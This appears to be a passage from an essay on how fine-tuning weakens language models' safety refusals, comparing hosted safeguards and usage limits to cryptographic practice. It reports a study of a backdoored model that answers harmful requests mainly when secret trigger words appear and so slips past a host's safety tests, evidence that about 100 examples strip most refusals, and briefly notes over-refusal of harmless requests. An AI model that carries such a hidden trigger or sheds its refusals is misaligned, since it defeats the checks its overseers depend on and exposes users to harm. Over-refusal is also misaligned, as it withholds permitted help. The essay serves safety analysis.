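Seth and colleagues report stronger results from newer training methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on legal data reduced Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 80.3% to 51.9%, while the best of these methods resulted in a rate of 93.6%. A rate above the original may not be an improvement, since a model may also refuse more harmless requests. Several other methods were barely better than ordinary fine-tuning, so a library's maintainers would need to test a default carefully before choosing it.

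A company that hosts a model can enforce conditions, not just recommend them. It can apply the template itself, as Tink does with nonce generation. It can also add refusal examples to every customer's training data and refuse to serve a fine-tuned model that fails a safety test. Finally, it can run filters outside the model, which still work if fine-tuning has weakened the model's own refusals. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the three incidents.

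A host's safety tests are better at catching mistakes than deliberate evasion. Qi and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained a few secret words. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of test requests without those words, a rate similar to that of some unmodified models, but to 63.3% of the same requests with the words added.

Published usage limits are harder to transfer from cryptography to AI models. NIST can cap AES-GCM at 2³² messages with random nonces because a formula gives the probability of a repeated nonce, but no formula gives a safe number of fine-tuning examples. In Guo's experiments, 100 examples were enough to remove most refusals, while Gemma's average refusal rate didn't change after one full pass of fine-tuning on a set of math problems. Developers could limit the measured damage instead of the amount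 of training by publishing the tests they used and a minimum score for any modified version.

Some fine-tuning methods make the failure more gradual, as misuse-resistant encryption does. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes one that preserved many more refusals than ordinary fine-tuning on math problems, with competitive math scores. But the method can noticeably lower math accuracy. In a harsher experiment with harmful training data, another model solved 63.5% of the math problems with this method and 72.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that two methods for limiting changes to the model helped with small datasets but protected less as datasets grew. None of these methods has a proven limit on how much safety can be lost, so they are not misuse-resistant in the cryptographic sense.

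### Models without a host

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, change and run them, and no host can enforce a template, test or filter. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 models on the sharing site Hugging Face tagged as derivatives of four small open models. Their makers adapted some for tasks such as programming and deliberately removed refusals from others. The count doesn't show how many of these models people use or how many became less safe by accident.

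The original developer can still supply a good template, a safer training program and a set of tests, but can't make anyone use them. A safer new version also doesn't repair existing derivatives, just as products with old copies of OpenSSL's code still lacked an error check after OpenSSL added it. The EU's rules will apply to some companies that deploy these models, but only for high-risk uses.

Seth and colleagues argue that whoever fine-tunes a model is usually in the best position to measure and repair the damage to its safety properties. Fraser and colleagues think that most well-intentioned developers probably don't know this damage exists.
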